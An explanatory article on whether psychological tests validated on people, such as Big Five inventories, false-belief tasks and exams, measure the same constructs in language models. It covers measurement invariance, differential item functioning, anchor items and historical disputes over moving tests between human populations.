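# Whether tests validated on people measure the same thing in language models

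## Tests built to tell people apart, and how language models take them

Psychological and educational tests are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare people. They can measure how outgoing an adult is, whether a child can follow what somebody else believes, or how much chemistry a student knows. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Since most tests consist of words, a model can take them almost as printed, and its answers can be scored on the same scale as a person's. Researchers disagree about whether the score means the same thing for a model as for a person.

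*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, traces the practice of giving human tests to machines back to 1964, when a program solved parts of intelligence tests. The studies in the review cover personality, values, moral judgement, political attitudes, reasoning errors, emotional understanding and intelligence, and a single language model can now take tests of all of them.

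### What a test is made of

Psychologists can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from what a person does or from how strongly the person agrees with statements such as "I like to go to parties". Each statement, question or puzzle in a test is an item, and the attribute the tester wants to measure, here extraversion, is the construct. According to most testing theory, people differ in some unobserved quantity, the latent trait, and those differences cause the differences in their answers. The score, usually a sum or an average over the items, is an estimate of the trait.

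Agreeing with a test item can indicate more of a trait or less of it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give a pair of items for neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and distress. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less. Before averaging, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers, so that on a scale from 1 to 5 a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2. A worrier answers high on the first item and low on the second, and both answers raise the score. Someone who agrees with everything answers high on both, and after the flip the two answers average to the middle of the scale.

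A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. One way to check this is to repeat the test some weeks later. Another, which needs only one sitting, is to check whether people who score high on one item also score high on the rest. This is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items and the average correlation between pairs of them. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.81, which most researchers would call good. Sixty items with an average correlation of only 0.1 give 0.87, because alpha rises with the number of items. Alpha also doesn't show why the items correlate. A vocabulary test would have the same alpha if it were titled "Honesty Scale". A high alpha is therefore not enough to establish construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct.

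Interpreting a single score also requires a comparison. Psychologists use norms, the distribution of scores in a reference population. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) cites a reference sample in which average scores on five personality traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 3.3 would be above average on one of those traits and below average on another.

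These tests depend on differences between people. Sühr and colleagues describe how test makers build a personality inventory for a population such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. The makers first decide which traits they think lie behind the behaviour. They then write items, collect answers from a sample of that population and run a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of latent traits that could explain why some answers rise and fall together. They drop the items that fit badly, write new ones and repeat the process, keeping some answers aside to check the final selection. An item that everyone answers alike, such as "I have a body", is useless for this purpose, even if the answers are true.

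So the evidence for a test applies to the population it came from. Even alpha depends on the respondents as well as the questionnaire, because the correlations between items shrink when people hardly differ in the trait. Sühr and colleagues give the example of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, which nobody would use to assess young children because its makers built it for older adolescents. A test that hasn't been validated in a new group may still work well there, but somebody has to check.

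### False beliefs, the Big Five, dark traits and exams

The false-belief task comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and beliefs to others and use them to predict what others will do. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, an experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. Children under about four tend to choose the box, where the marble really is. The experimenter also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to identify children who have lost track of the story. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a second standard version, the Smarties task, in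 which a child discovers that a sweet packet holds something else, usually pencils. The child then has to predict what another child who has not looked inside will expect to find.

Most adults answer questions about such simple stories correctly nearly every time, so the task gives almost no information about differences between adults, though it does separate three-year-olds from five-year-olds. Models usually receive the story as text, without dolls acting it out.

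Big Five inventories measure five broad personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One of the longest in common use, the IPIP-NEO-300, has 300 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Each trait has six narrower facets with ten items apiece, and about half the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses data from 307,313 people who answered all 300 items. For a quicker test, researchers use the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which has 44-item and 10-item versions.

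Two kinds of questionnaire are relevant to deception. A lie scale is a few items in a longer questionnaire that describe virtues almost nobody has without exception. One example is "Do you always practice what you preach?", from a 24-question version of the psychologist Hans Eysenck's personality questionnaire. A person who claims many of these virtues is probably trying to look good, so the tester treats their other answers with suspicion. The Short Dark Triad, which Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published in 2014, asks about manipulation directly. It has 27 statements, nine each for Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain), narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness, at levels found in the general population). A typical statement is "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". Only five of the 27 are reverse-keyed,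 meaning that agreement lowers the score, and none of those five measures Machiavellianism.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on the SAT and on the entrance tests for American graduate and law schools with the distribution of human scores. Sühr and colleagues note that the reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 had similar tables. Exams resemble AI benchmarks, the question sets developers use to rank their models, but the two have different origins. According to Ye and colleagues, benchmark makers tend to gather a very large number of questions to cover a task and then average the accuracy. They can score a single model without a sample of respondents, and often without a precise definition of the ability.

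Exams and false-belief stories are capability tests. They have right answers, and the score is supposed to show what a respondent can do. Big Five inventories and the Short Dark Triad are propensity tests, which have no right answers and are about what a respondent tends to do. The two can go wrong in different ways. A student who knows no chemistry can't pass a chemistry exam just by deciding to, but may pass after seeing the questions beforehand. A model may also reach the right answers in some way that test makers never had to guard against in people. On a propensity test, anyone can decide to tick "agree strongly" beside a flattering statement, so the score is worth little unless it matches what the respondent does elsewhere.

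### Giving a test to a model

Nearly all the models in these studies have gone through instruction tuning. In this stage, developers take a model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing and train it to follow requests as an assistant would, using example answers and human judgements of the model's own answers.

The tester starts with a prompt, the text that the model receives. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models and describe the procedure in unusual detail in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. A system message, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, set out the task and how an AI should relate human-centred items to itself. The user's message then contained one item and its permitted answers. The plan was to give each model 157 items in two languages,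 five times each, for a total of 14,130 questions.

Studies differ in the role they give the model. Meyer and colleagues told each model to act as a respondent. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), the models answered Eysenck's questions as invented people, or personas. A score may therefore describe the assistant, a generic survey-taker or a fictional character, and researchers disagree about which of these should count as one respondent.

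People answer a questionnaire item by ticking a box, but a model may write several paragraphs unless it is told how to answer. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) therefore uses prompts that ask for one of five exact phrases, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and state that any other answer is invalid. One version lists the phrases from high to low and another from low to high, so researchers can check whether order alone changes the answer. For models whose inner workings are open to outsiders, Meyer and colleagues also used software that blocks every output except the valid options.

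The tester must also choose between starting a new conversation for each item and keeping all the items in one. People normally see the whole questionnaire and remember their earlier answers. Shao and colleagues sent every item separately so that no answer could influence the next, whereas in *The Personality Trap* the prompt contained the complete questionnaire. The choice can change the result. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, cast chatbots as psychotherapy clients before testing them. According to The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the questionnaire when they received it all at once, and gave healthy-looking answers. Symptom scores rose significantly when the same questions came one at a time. It isn't clear which arrangement better matches the way people take the test. Sending items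 separately removes the influence of earlier answers, but that influence was normally present when the human norms were established.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each word. At zero the model always picks the most probable next word, so its answers are close to repeatable. At higher settings the same item can draw different answers on different runs. Meyer and colleagues used zero. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked each item 30 times at a temperature of 1.0 and averaged the answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested every item under three system prompts and three temperatures, with three runs of each combination, for 27 answers per item. Thirty runs of one model mostly show how steady that model is, and are not equivalent to data from thirty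 people, so Contreras weighted the runs in the factor analysis to make each model count once.

A program then parses the replies, turning each into a number or marking it as unusable. Contreras obtained usable answers from 99.96% of some 258,000 replies. Shao and colleagues got no valid answer for 13.32% of items, even though they allowed up to five attempts per item and kept the first valid answer. This rate was highest for DeepSeek-V3.2 (37.81%) and lowest for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (1.94%). The overall rate was also higher in English (17.16%) than in Chinese (9.48%). These figures combine outright refusals, replies that the item does not apply to an AI, and formatting failures. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from the items. Contreras wrote most of his for language models and avoided phrases such as "I feel", while Shao and colleagues used questionnaires written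 for people.

The missing answers were unevenly spread across traits. On their Big Five inventory, Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to about a quarter of the extraversion items, but fewer than 3.4% of the items on dominance or sadistic impulses went unanswered. Models readily denied being cruel but were more reluctant to describe their social lives. The scoring hides these gaps because the researchers flipped the reverse-keyed answers and then averaged whatever valid items remained for each trait, so the extraversion scores of two models can rest on different questions. The 13.32% also understates how often models first declined or gave an unusable reply, because a refusal followed by an answer on a later attempt counts as an answer.

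### From a score to a claim about the model

Public reports leave out most of this. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a study of 18 models, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the article, chatbots mimic human personality traits and "their personality can be reliably tested and precisely shaped". A general reader will take that to mean that the test results are true of the chatbots, but in the technical sense "reliable" means only that a test gives consistent results. The study also offered evidence of validity, though Meyer and colleagues argue that its results need re-examination. Gregory Serapio-García, one of the study's lead authors, was more cautious than the headline, warning in the same article that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable on a questionnaire and yet "behave aggressively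 when carrying out real-world tasks with the same prompts".

Sühr and colleagues make the sceptical case by comparing a human test given to a language model to a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. The comparison is a little unfair, because everyone knows that a robot arm has no pulse. People disagree about whether a language model has anything that deserves to be called agreeableness, or can reason about what a character such as Sally believes, and the tests were supposed to help settle those questions.

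When a person scores 4.5 out of 5 on agreeableness, a psychologist can compare that score with other people's and expect the person to behave, on average, somewhat more kindly than someone who scores 2. When can we interpret a language model's 4.5 the same way?

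## What "the same construct" requires: measurement invariance and differential item functioning

A score of 4.5 means the same thing for a person and a language model only if the two would answer in the same way, apart from chance, when they have the same amount of the trait. Psychometricians, who study how tests work, call this property measurement invariance. They developed checks for it so that they could compare groups of people, such as men and women or speakers of different languages. It is mathematically possible to use the same checks on language models, but several of the conditions are hard to meet.

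### From a trait to an answer

Most checks on questionnaires start from the linear factor model, a simple equation for the answer to one item:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The loading is how many points the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word, or an outgoing person's dislike of loud music when the item is about parties. Nobody can observe the trait directly, so it has no natural unit and researchers have to choose a scale for it.

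Suppose an extraversion item has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.8 for people, but an intercept of 2.8 and a loading of 0.2 for language models. Ignoring error, a person with a trait level of 1 answers 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and a language model with the same level answers 2.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.0. The last column below gives the trait level a tester would infer for the language model using the human intercept and loading.

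| True trait level | Person's answer | Language model's answer | Level inferred for the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.75 |

At a trait level of 1, the language model looks slightly more extraverted than a human with the same trait level, and at 3 it looks much less so. The two lines cross at about 1.33, so no single correction, such as subtracting half a point from every language model's score, would fix the comparison. Differences between language models also look smaller than they are, so two models that are 2 units apart appear to be only half a unit apart. If a language model averaged 4.5 on items like this, we would estimate its trait level at about 3.1 using the human numbers, but at 8.5 using its own.

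### Meredith's definition

Researchers usually take their formal definition from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to earlier work by Mellenbergh:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x stands for the answers, w for the trait and v for the group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers in every group, so once their trait level is known, knowing their group doesn't help predict their answers.

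The groups may still differ in the trait itself. People in a country that is more hostile to immigration should score higher on a questionnaire about that hostility. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing comparable scores with equal ones. Two groups can have the same average score on a test that works differently in each, or different averages on a test that works the same way in both.

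Meredith's own data include a violation of invariance. He analysed twelve cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men had taken at about age 53. Three broad abilities explained most of the pattern in the scores, but the model fitted well only when he let men and women with equal abilities have different average scores on particular tests. One was a test of general information, where Meredith attributed the gap to the men having had more education. A psychologist who treated that test as a pure measure of ability would have mistaken the effect of schooling for a difference in ability.

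The definition also assumes that the trait can meaningfully be measured in the population. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, point out that anyone who applies a personality test to a language model assumes that the model has personality in the human sense. If the test turns out not to be invariant, that assumption may be wrong, or the items may be poor measures of a trait the model does have.

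### Four levels of invariance

Exact equality of whole distributions is a strict requirement that many comparisons don't need. Researchers therefore distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which trait | The general structure only |
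| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait varies with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the amount of error | Average trait levels, and individual scores more fairly |

Configural invariance would fail if, for example, the extraversion items grouped together in people but split into unrelated clusters in language models. If it holds, the items form the same clusters in both populations. That isn't enough to compare the two numerically, because an item might be a strong sign of extraversion in one and a weak sign in the other.

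With metric invariance, a one-unit difference in the trait changes answers by the same amount in both groups. Leitgöb and colleagues use the example of attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States. If the loadings match, researchers can compare how much attitudes change with age in the two countries. The comparison is valid even if all Germans answer half a point higher than Americans with the same attitude, because adding a constant to every German's answer does not alter how those answers vary with age.

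The same half point would invalidate a comparison of averages. With a loading of 0.8 in both countries, it would look like a difference of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6 units, in the attitude. Researchers therefore need scalar invariance to compare averages, though they disagree about how strictly to require it, even among people. The claim that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person is a comparison of averages. The extraversion item with loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 already fails at the metric level.

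Psychometricians disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies skip it, because unequal error does not distort the estimated averages of the trait. Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing constructs across groups. Meredith thought that fairness in hiring and admissions required it. Unequal error can give equally able applicants different chances of admission. Suppose that applicants need a score of 4 to get in, and that two equally able applicants from different groups both have an expected score of 3.5. If the error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in one group and 0.5 in the other, their chances of admission are about 2% and 16%.

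The answer depends on whether the comparison is between group averages or individual scores. Language models add a complication because the tester partly controls the amount of error through the temperature setting. The same model might match the amount of human error at one temperature but not at another.

### How researchers test for it

The usual method is confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher states in advance which items should measure which trait, and software estimates the loadings, intercepts and error variances that best reproduce the data.

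Software estimates loadings on an unobserved trait from covariances, which measure how much the answers to two items rise and fall together. If two items share one trait, their errors are unrelated, and the researcher sets the variance of the trait to 1, then their covariance should equal the product of their loadings. If three items have covariances of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, for example, loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 reproduce all three, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Four items have six covariances but only four loadings, so there may be no set of loadings that fits them all. A bad mismatch is evidence against the theory that one trait underlies the answers.

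To compare two groups, researchers first fit the same factor model to both but estimate its parameters separately for each group. They then force the loadings to be equal and see how much worse the fit becomes. If the fit hardly changes, they do the same with the intercepts and sometimes the error variances.

The basic measure of misfit is the chi-square statistic. When a factor model is correct, chi-square should be close to the degrees of freedom, which is the number of pieces of data minus the number of values estimated from them. But in a large sample, even a trivial mismatch makes chi-square significantly too high, so most researchers also report two other indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factor model fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the excess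 misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, and its best value is 0. Under common guidelines, CFI should be at least about 0.95 and RMSEA no more than about 0.06. Leitgöb and colleagues give the usual rule that CFI should not fall by more than about 0.01 from one level of invariance to the next.

*Development and validation of the perceived university employment support scale* gives a typical example, comparing male and female students (560 in all). With the model's parameters estimated separately for each sex, chi-square was 576.5 on 328 degrees of freedom, CFI was 0.973 and RMSEA was 0.052. Forcing the loadings to be equal added 16 degrees of freedom but raised chi-square by only 7.4, less than chance alone would usually produce, and CFI rose to 0.974. In the last step, with intercepts and error variances also equal, CFI was 0.976 and RMSEA was 0.046, so the paper reports that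 the scale had strict invariance. The indices improved because they are calculated so that a simpler factor model scores better if it fits almost as well.

Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, objects that researchers in this tradition are too easily satisfied with the configural model they start from. The student data illustrate the problem, because a chi-square of 576.5 on 328 degrees of freedom is far too high by the ordinary significance test. A small change in fit from one step to the next shows that the groups are alike in the numbers being compared, but if the theory behind those numbers is wrong for both groups, the result is weak evidence about the trait. This concern is stronger for language models, because nobody has a well-tested theory of what produces their answers.

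Full invariance rarely holds in survey data, even between human groups. Some researchers accept partial invariance, in which as few as two items per trait must have equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies that found this insufficient and more recent simulations that found it adequate in various conditions. They also describe newer methods that tolerate many small differences between groups, but advise caution when the differences are large or systematic. The differences between people and language models may well be of that kind.

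Sühr and colleagues compare how people and GPT-4 answer the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure open-mindedness. The item's loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 over 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness explains, 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

The drop in the loading from 0.60 to 0.25 does not by itself show that metric invariance fails, because these are standardised loadings, which depend on how much the respondents differ in the trait. Runs of a single language model may differ very little. Even if the item had the same unstandardised loading and error in GPT-4 as in people, its standardised loading would fall this much if the runs had only about 12% of the human variance in open-mindedness. There are other grounds for doubting that the item measures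 the same thing in GPT-4, since there it was almost as closely related to conscientiousness (−0.21) as to open-mindedness, whereas in people it was almost unrelated to conscientiousness (0.04). A proper test of metric invariance would compare the unstandardised loadings.

### Differential item functioning

Exams need a different equation, because answers are right or wrong. In the Rasch model, the simplest in a family of methods called item response theory, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty:

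P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. If the test is invariant, each item has the same difficulty in both groups.

This condition can fail completely without changing total scores. In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) took the answers of school students, mostly aged 11 or 12, to multiple-choice maths questions and shuffled each student's right and wrong marks among the questions. Every student's total stayed the same, and so did the distribution of scores, but the item difficulties estimated from the shuffled data had a correlation of only 0.07 with the original ones. Similar exam results for people and language models therefore do not show that the same questions are hard for both.

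Psychometricians look for such mismatches one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, if respondents of equal ability from two groups have different chances of getting it right. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, gives the example of a maths question written in difficult prose, which puts second-language speakers at a disadvantage against native speakers who are no better at maths.

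A difference in overall success on an item is not enough to show DIF. Suppose strong respondents have an 80% chance of answering correctly and weak ones a 40% chance, whichever group they belong to. If 80 of 100 people are strong but only 20 of 100 language models are, then on average 72% of the people and 48% of the models will answer correctly. The item has no DIF, and the gap reflects the difference in ability between the groups.

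DIF is uniform if the item favours the same group by the same odds at every ability level. It is non-uniform if the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability. In the linear factor model, unequal intercepts alone produce uniform DIF, and unequal loadings produce non-uniform DIF. The extraversion item with loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 has non-uniform DIF that switches direction at a trait level of 1.33.

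The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts respondents into ability levels and, within each level, compares the odds of a right answer between groups, here people and language models. The table shows invented results for 50 people and 50 language model runs at each of two levels.

| Ability level | People: right / wrong | Runs: right / wrong | Odds for people | Odds for runs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
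| Higher | 40 / 10 | 30 / 20 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 2.67 |
| Lower | 20 / 30 | 10 / 40 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 2.67 |

To combine the levels, the tester multiplies the people's right answers by the runs' wrong answers at each level and divides by the 100 respondents at that level. This gives 40 × 20 ÷ 100 = 8 at the higher level and 20 × 40 ÷ 100 = 8 at the lower, for a total of 16. The same calculation with the people's wrong answers and the runs' right answers gives 10 × 30 ÷ 100 = 3 and 30 × 10 ÷ 100 = 3, for a total of 6. The common odds ratio is 16 ÷ 6 = 2.67, so a person's odds of success are 2.67 times those of a language model of equal ability. This is a large effect under the guidelines that Zeinfeld and colleagues follow, from the American testing organisation ETS, which treat a ratio below 1.5 as negligible, from 1.5 to 2 as moderate and 2 or more as large. When language models have the advantage,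 the inverse values apply.

The method averages over levels, so it can miss DIF that changes direction between them. If the people at the lower level had got 10 right and the runs 20, the totals would have been 11 and 11, and the common ratio exactly 1. The item would have looked fair even though it strongly favoured people at one level and language models at the other.

Logistic regression avoids this problem by estimating the effect of ability and the effect of group together:

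log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

P is the chance of a right answer, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. R is the rest score, the number of right answers on all the other items, so the item being tested doesn't affect the measure of ability. G is 0 for a person and 1 for a language model. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the DIF is uniform. In the table's example, β₂ would be about −0.98, the logarithm of 1 ÷ 2.67. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage depends on ability and the DIF is non-uniform.

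Researchers fit the equation with ability alone, then add the group term, then the combined term, and test whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would. In a large sample, even a tiny improvement can be statistically significant, so Zeinfeld and colleagues also require McFadden's R², a measure of fit, to rise by at least 0.035.

DIF analyses often flag items that have no DIF and miss items that do. With the usual 5% threshold, an analysis of a 60-item test will flag about three items on average even if none has DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing company ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the ETS rule for large DIF often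 misses items that have it, even in big samples.

### Anchor items

All these calculations depend on knowing which people and which language models have equal ability. The tester normally judges this from the rest of the test, which may be biased too.

Suppose eight of the ten questions on an exam appeared, with their answers, in a language model's training text. The model is only as able as a person who would get six right, but it gets nine because it had seen those eight. A tester who matches test takers by total score will therefore compare it with people who also got nine but know the subject much better. The model does worse than these people on the two unfamiliar questions, so the only two fair questions appear biased against it, and its advantage on the other eight looks smaller than it is.

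If the language model had seen all ten questions and gained equally on each, there would be no sign of DIF, and the model would look more able than it was. Questionnaires have the same problem. When every item has a loading of 0.8, raising all the intercepts from 2 to 2.8 has the same effect on the expected answers as raising the trait by one unit. No analysis of those answers alone can separate a bias shared by all the items from a real difference in the trait.

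To avoid this circularity, testers need anchor items, which they have good reason to believe work the same way in both groups. They then match respondents on the anchors and examine the other items. Factor analysis has a similar requirement. To put two groups on a common scale, researchers have to set some parameters equal across them, often the loading and intercept of one item. If that item is biased, the estimates for all the others will be biased too.

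Without known anchors, testers often purify the matching score by removing the flagged items, recalculating everyone's score and testing again. Zwick found that this helps when DIF mostly favours one group but can make detection worse when the biases roughly balance out. She advises purifying when the likely pattern is unknown. But purification is unreliable when most of the test is biased, and in the exam with eight familiar questions it might well remove the two fair ones.

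Exams have a plausible source of anchors, since testers can write new questions after a language model's training has ended. The model can't have seen these questions before, though they might still work differently for people and language models for other reasons. It is much harder to think of a personality item that testers could know in advance would work the same way in both. They would need evidence about the trait from outside the questionnaire, but people usually give the questionnaire to get that evidence.

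### How many respondents, and which ones

He-Yueya and colleagues needed at least 150 students to get stable difficulty estimates from their maths data. For vocabulary exercises from the language-learning app Duolingo, they used 500 learners, because the learners were right more than 87% of the time and so made few mistakes from which to estimate difficulty. Strong language models create the same problem on easy exams. If they all score higher than every person, they can't be matched with people, however many runs the tester collects. Zeinfeld and colleagues had to leave out the people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range.

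The respondents also have to be independent, and repeated runs of a language model aren't. Zeinfeld and colleagues pooled 20 runs from each of six chatbots, for a total of 120. If runs of the same chatbot had a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula from survey research would give an effective sample size of 120 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or roughly 11 independent respondents, for estimating the chatbots' average score.

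Factor analysis also needs respondents who differ in the trait. In their 2023 experiments, Sühr and colleagues found that runs varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures, unless they assigned personas or fixed the answer to the first question in advance. Assigning a different persona to each run creates variation, but the loadings then describe differences between the characters a language model can play, which may have little to do with how it behaves without a persona.

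Comparing many different language models is closer to comparing many people, but the number of models is misleading as a sample size. Sühr and colleagues (2026) mention a public leaderboard with some 4,500 language models, many of which developers had adapted from a handful of originals. They add that nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be.

### The same pattern from different causes

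Even if a researcher solved all these problems and a test showed scalar invariance between people and language models, Meredith proved that the items could still be biased. Each item depends partly on something specific to it. For example, an item about parties depends partly on how much the respondent likes parties. If that specific factor affects answers twice as strongly in one group, the loadings and averages can stay equal and the data will pass the scalar test, but two respondents who differ only in group will give different answers. The data would look the same if that group's members simply varied more in how much they like parties. Meredith thought a test of strict invariance would almost certainly expose such a bias, but he argued this on grounds of probability and did not prove it.

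Even strict invariance would not show what caused the answers. A program could take a Big Five inventory by copying out a completed questionnaire chosen at random from a large file of human answers. Over many sittings, its answers would have the same factors, loadings, intercepts and error variances as the human data, so it would pass at all four levels despite having no extraversion. A language model that has learned from human writing which answers tend to go together could produce part of the same pattern by imitation. The program's copying could be detected only by comparing its scores with something else, such as its next sitting, which a high extraversion score would not help predict.

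## What happened when tests were moved between human populations

Psychologists faced these problems long before language models existed, because they have often given tests to people quite unlike those the tests were developed on. Arguments about the results tend to confuse invariance with norming, which means choosing a reference group to compare a score with.

Suppose scores on a memory test are normally distributed in two groups, with an average of 50 in the first, 45 in the second, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. Someone who scores 35 is at about the 7th percentile of the first group and the 16th percentile of the second. Switching from the first group's norms to the second's makes the person look less forgetful, but it doesn't show whether the questions work equally well in both groups.

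### Two American disputes over norms

American public employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer job seekers to employers. In the 1980s, many of these offices ranked Black applicants against other Black applicants, Hispanic applicants against other Hispanic applicants, and all other applicants against one another. Employers therefore received the same score for a Black applicant and a white applicant who were each at the 70th percentile of their group, although the white applicant had usually done better on the test.

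In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, gave a qualified defence of score adjustments. It argued that the test predicted job performance only modestly, not that the questions were biased. If scores correlate 0.3 with performance, and the same prediction line holds for both groups, then a gap of one standard deviation in average scores goes with a gap of only 0.3 standard deviations in average performance. An employer who hires from the top of a single list will therefore turn away a larger share of the good workers in the lower-scoring group than in the other. Opponents replied that the practice treated individuals differently because of their race. Congress sided with them in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bans adjusting scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

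Norms by race made it harder for Black players to receive money for dementia under the National Football League's settlement with retired players who had suffered concussions. To qualify, a player had to score well below the level doctors would expect of him. Doctors often used norms that assumed a lower average for Black men, so a Black player had to score lower than a white player to count as impaired. Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. Defenders of the norms said that without them doctors would diagnose too many healthy Black people as impaired. Critics said race was a crude substitute for schooling and other circumstances. The league and the players' lawyers agreed to abandon the practice in 2021, and a judge approved race-neutral scoring in 2022.

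The settlement was supposed to compensate players for decline, so ideally each player's score would have been compared with his own score from before his injuries, which a racial average estimates poorly. Separate norms for each group also remove the whole gap between group averages, whatever caused it. If biased questions account for two points of a five-point gap and unequal schooling for the other three, separate norms remove all five. Only research on invariance could distinguish the two causes.

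### Rising IQ scores

New norms can also hide a failure of invariance. Test makers set the average IQ of a reference sample to 100 and occasionally collect a new sample. During much of the 20th century, later generations got more questions right than earlier ones, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The average IQ stayed at about 100 only because test makers kept updating the norms.

The higher raw scores might mean that people had become more intelligent, or that the tests had become easier for people of the same intelligence. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) used factor analysis to compare generations on five tests. Three of the data sets were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from other researchers' earlier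 studies.

The tests were not measurement invariant between generations. Some subtests were uniformly biased in favour of one generation, so the score gains can't be attributed entirely to increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. Intelligence may still have risen, but the raw scores can't show by how much. The Dutch groups lived in the same country only 11 to 32 years apart, a much smaller change than moving a test from people to language models.

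### The Big Five in the Bolivian Amazon

By the early 2000s, researchers had found the Big Five in more than 50 societies, but mostly among students and other people who could read. In 2013, *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, by Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, reported results from 632 Tsimane adults in lowland Bolivia. The Tsimane live by farming, fishing and hunting, and the adults in the sample averaged 1.2 years of schooling.

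The researchers translated the Big Five Inventory with bilingual Tsimane colleagues, and another translator translated it back into Spanish as a check. Tsimane has no word for art, so the item "few artistic interests" became a description of someone who doesn't like to play music, sing, tell stories or draw. The researchers dropped an item about imagination because they couldn't find a phrase that people understood consistently. An interviewer read the other 43 items aloud, and people answered on a five-point scale illustrated with drawings.

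The five traits did not emerge among the Tsimane. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.31 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness. The five-factor model fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.716. Its RMSEA of 0.059 looked acceptable, but RMSEA can overstate fit when items are only weakly related. The researchers also rotated the Tsimane factors to match those of American students as closely as possible and calculated a congruence coefficient, which measures how similar two sets of loadings are. It averaged 0.62 across the five traits, below the usual standard of 0.90 for a good match.

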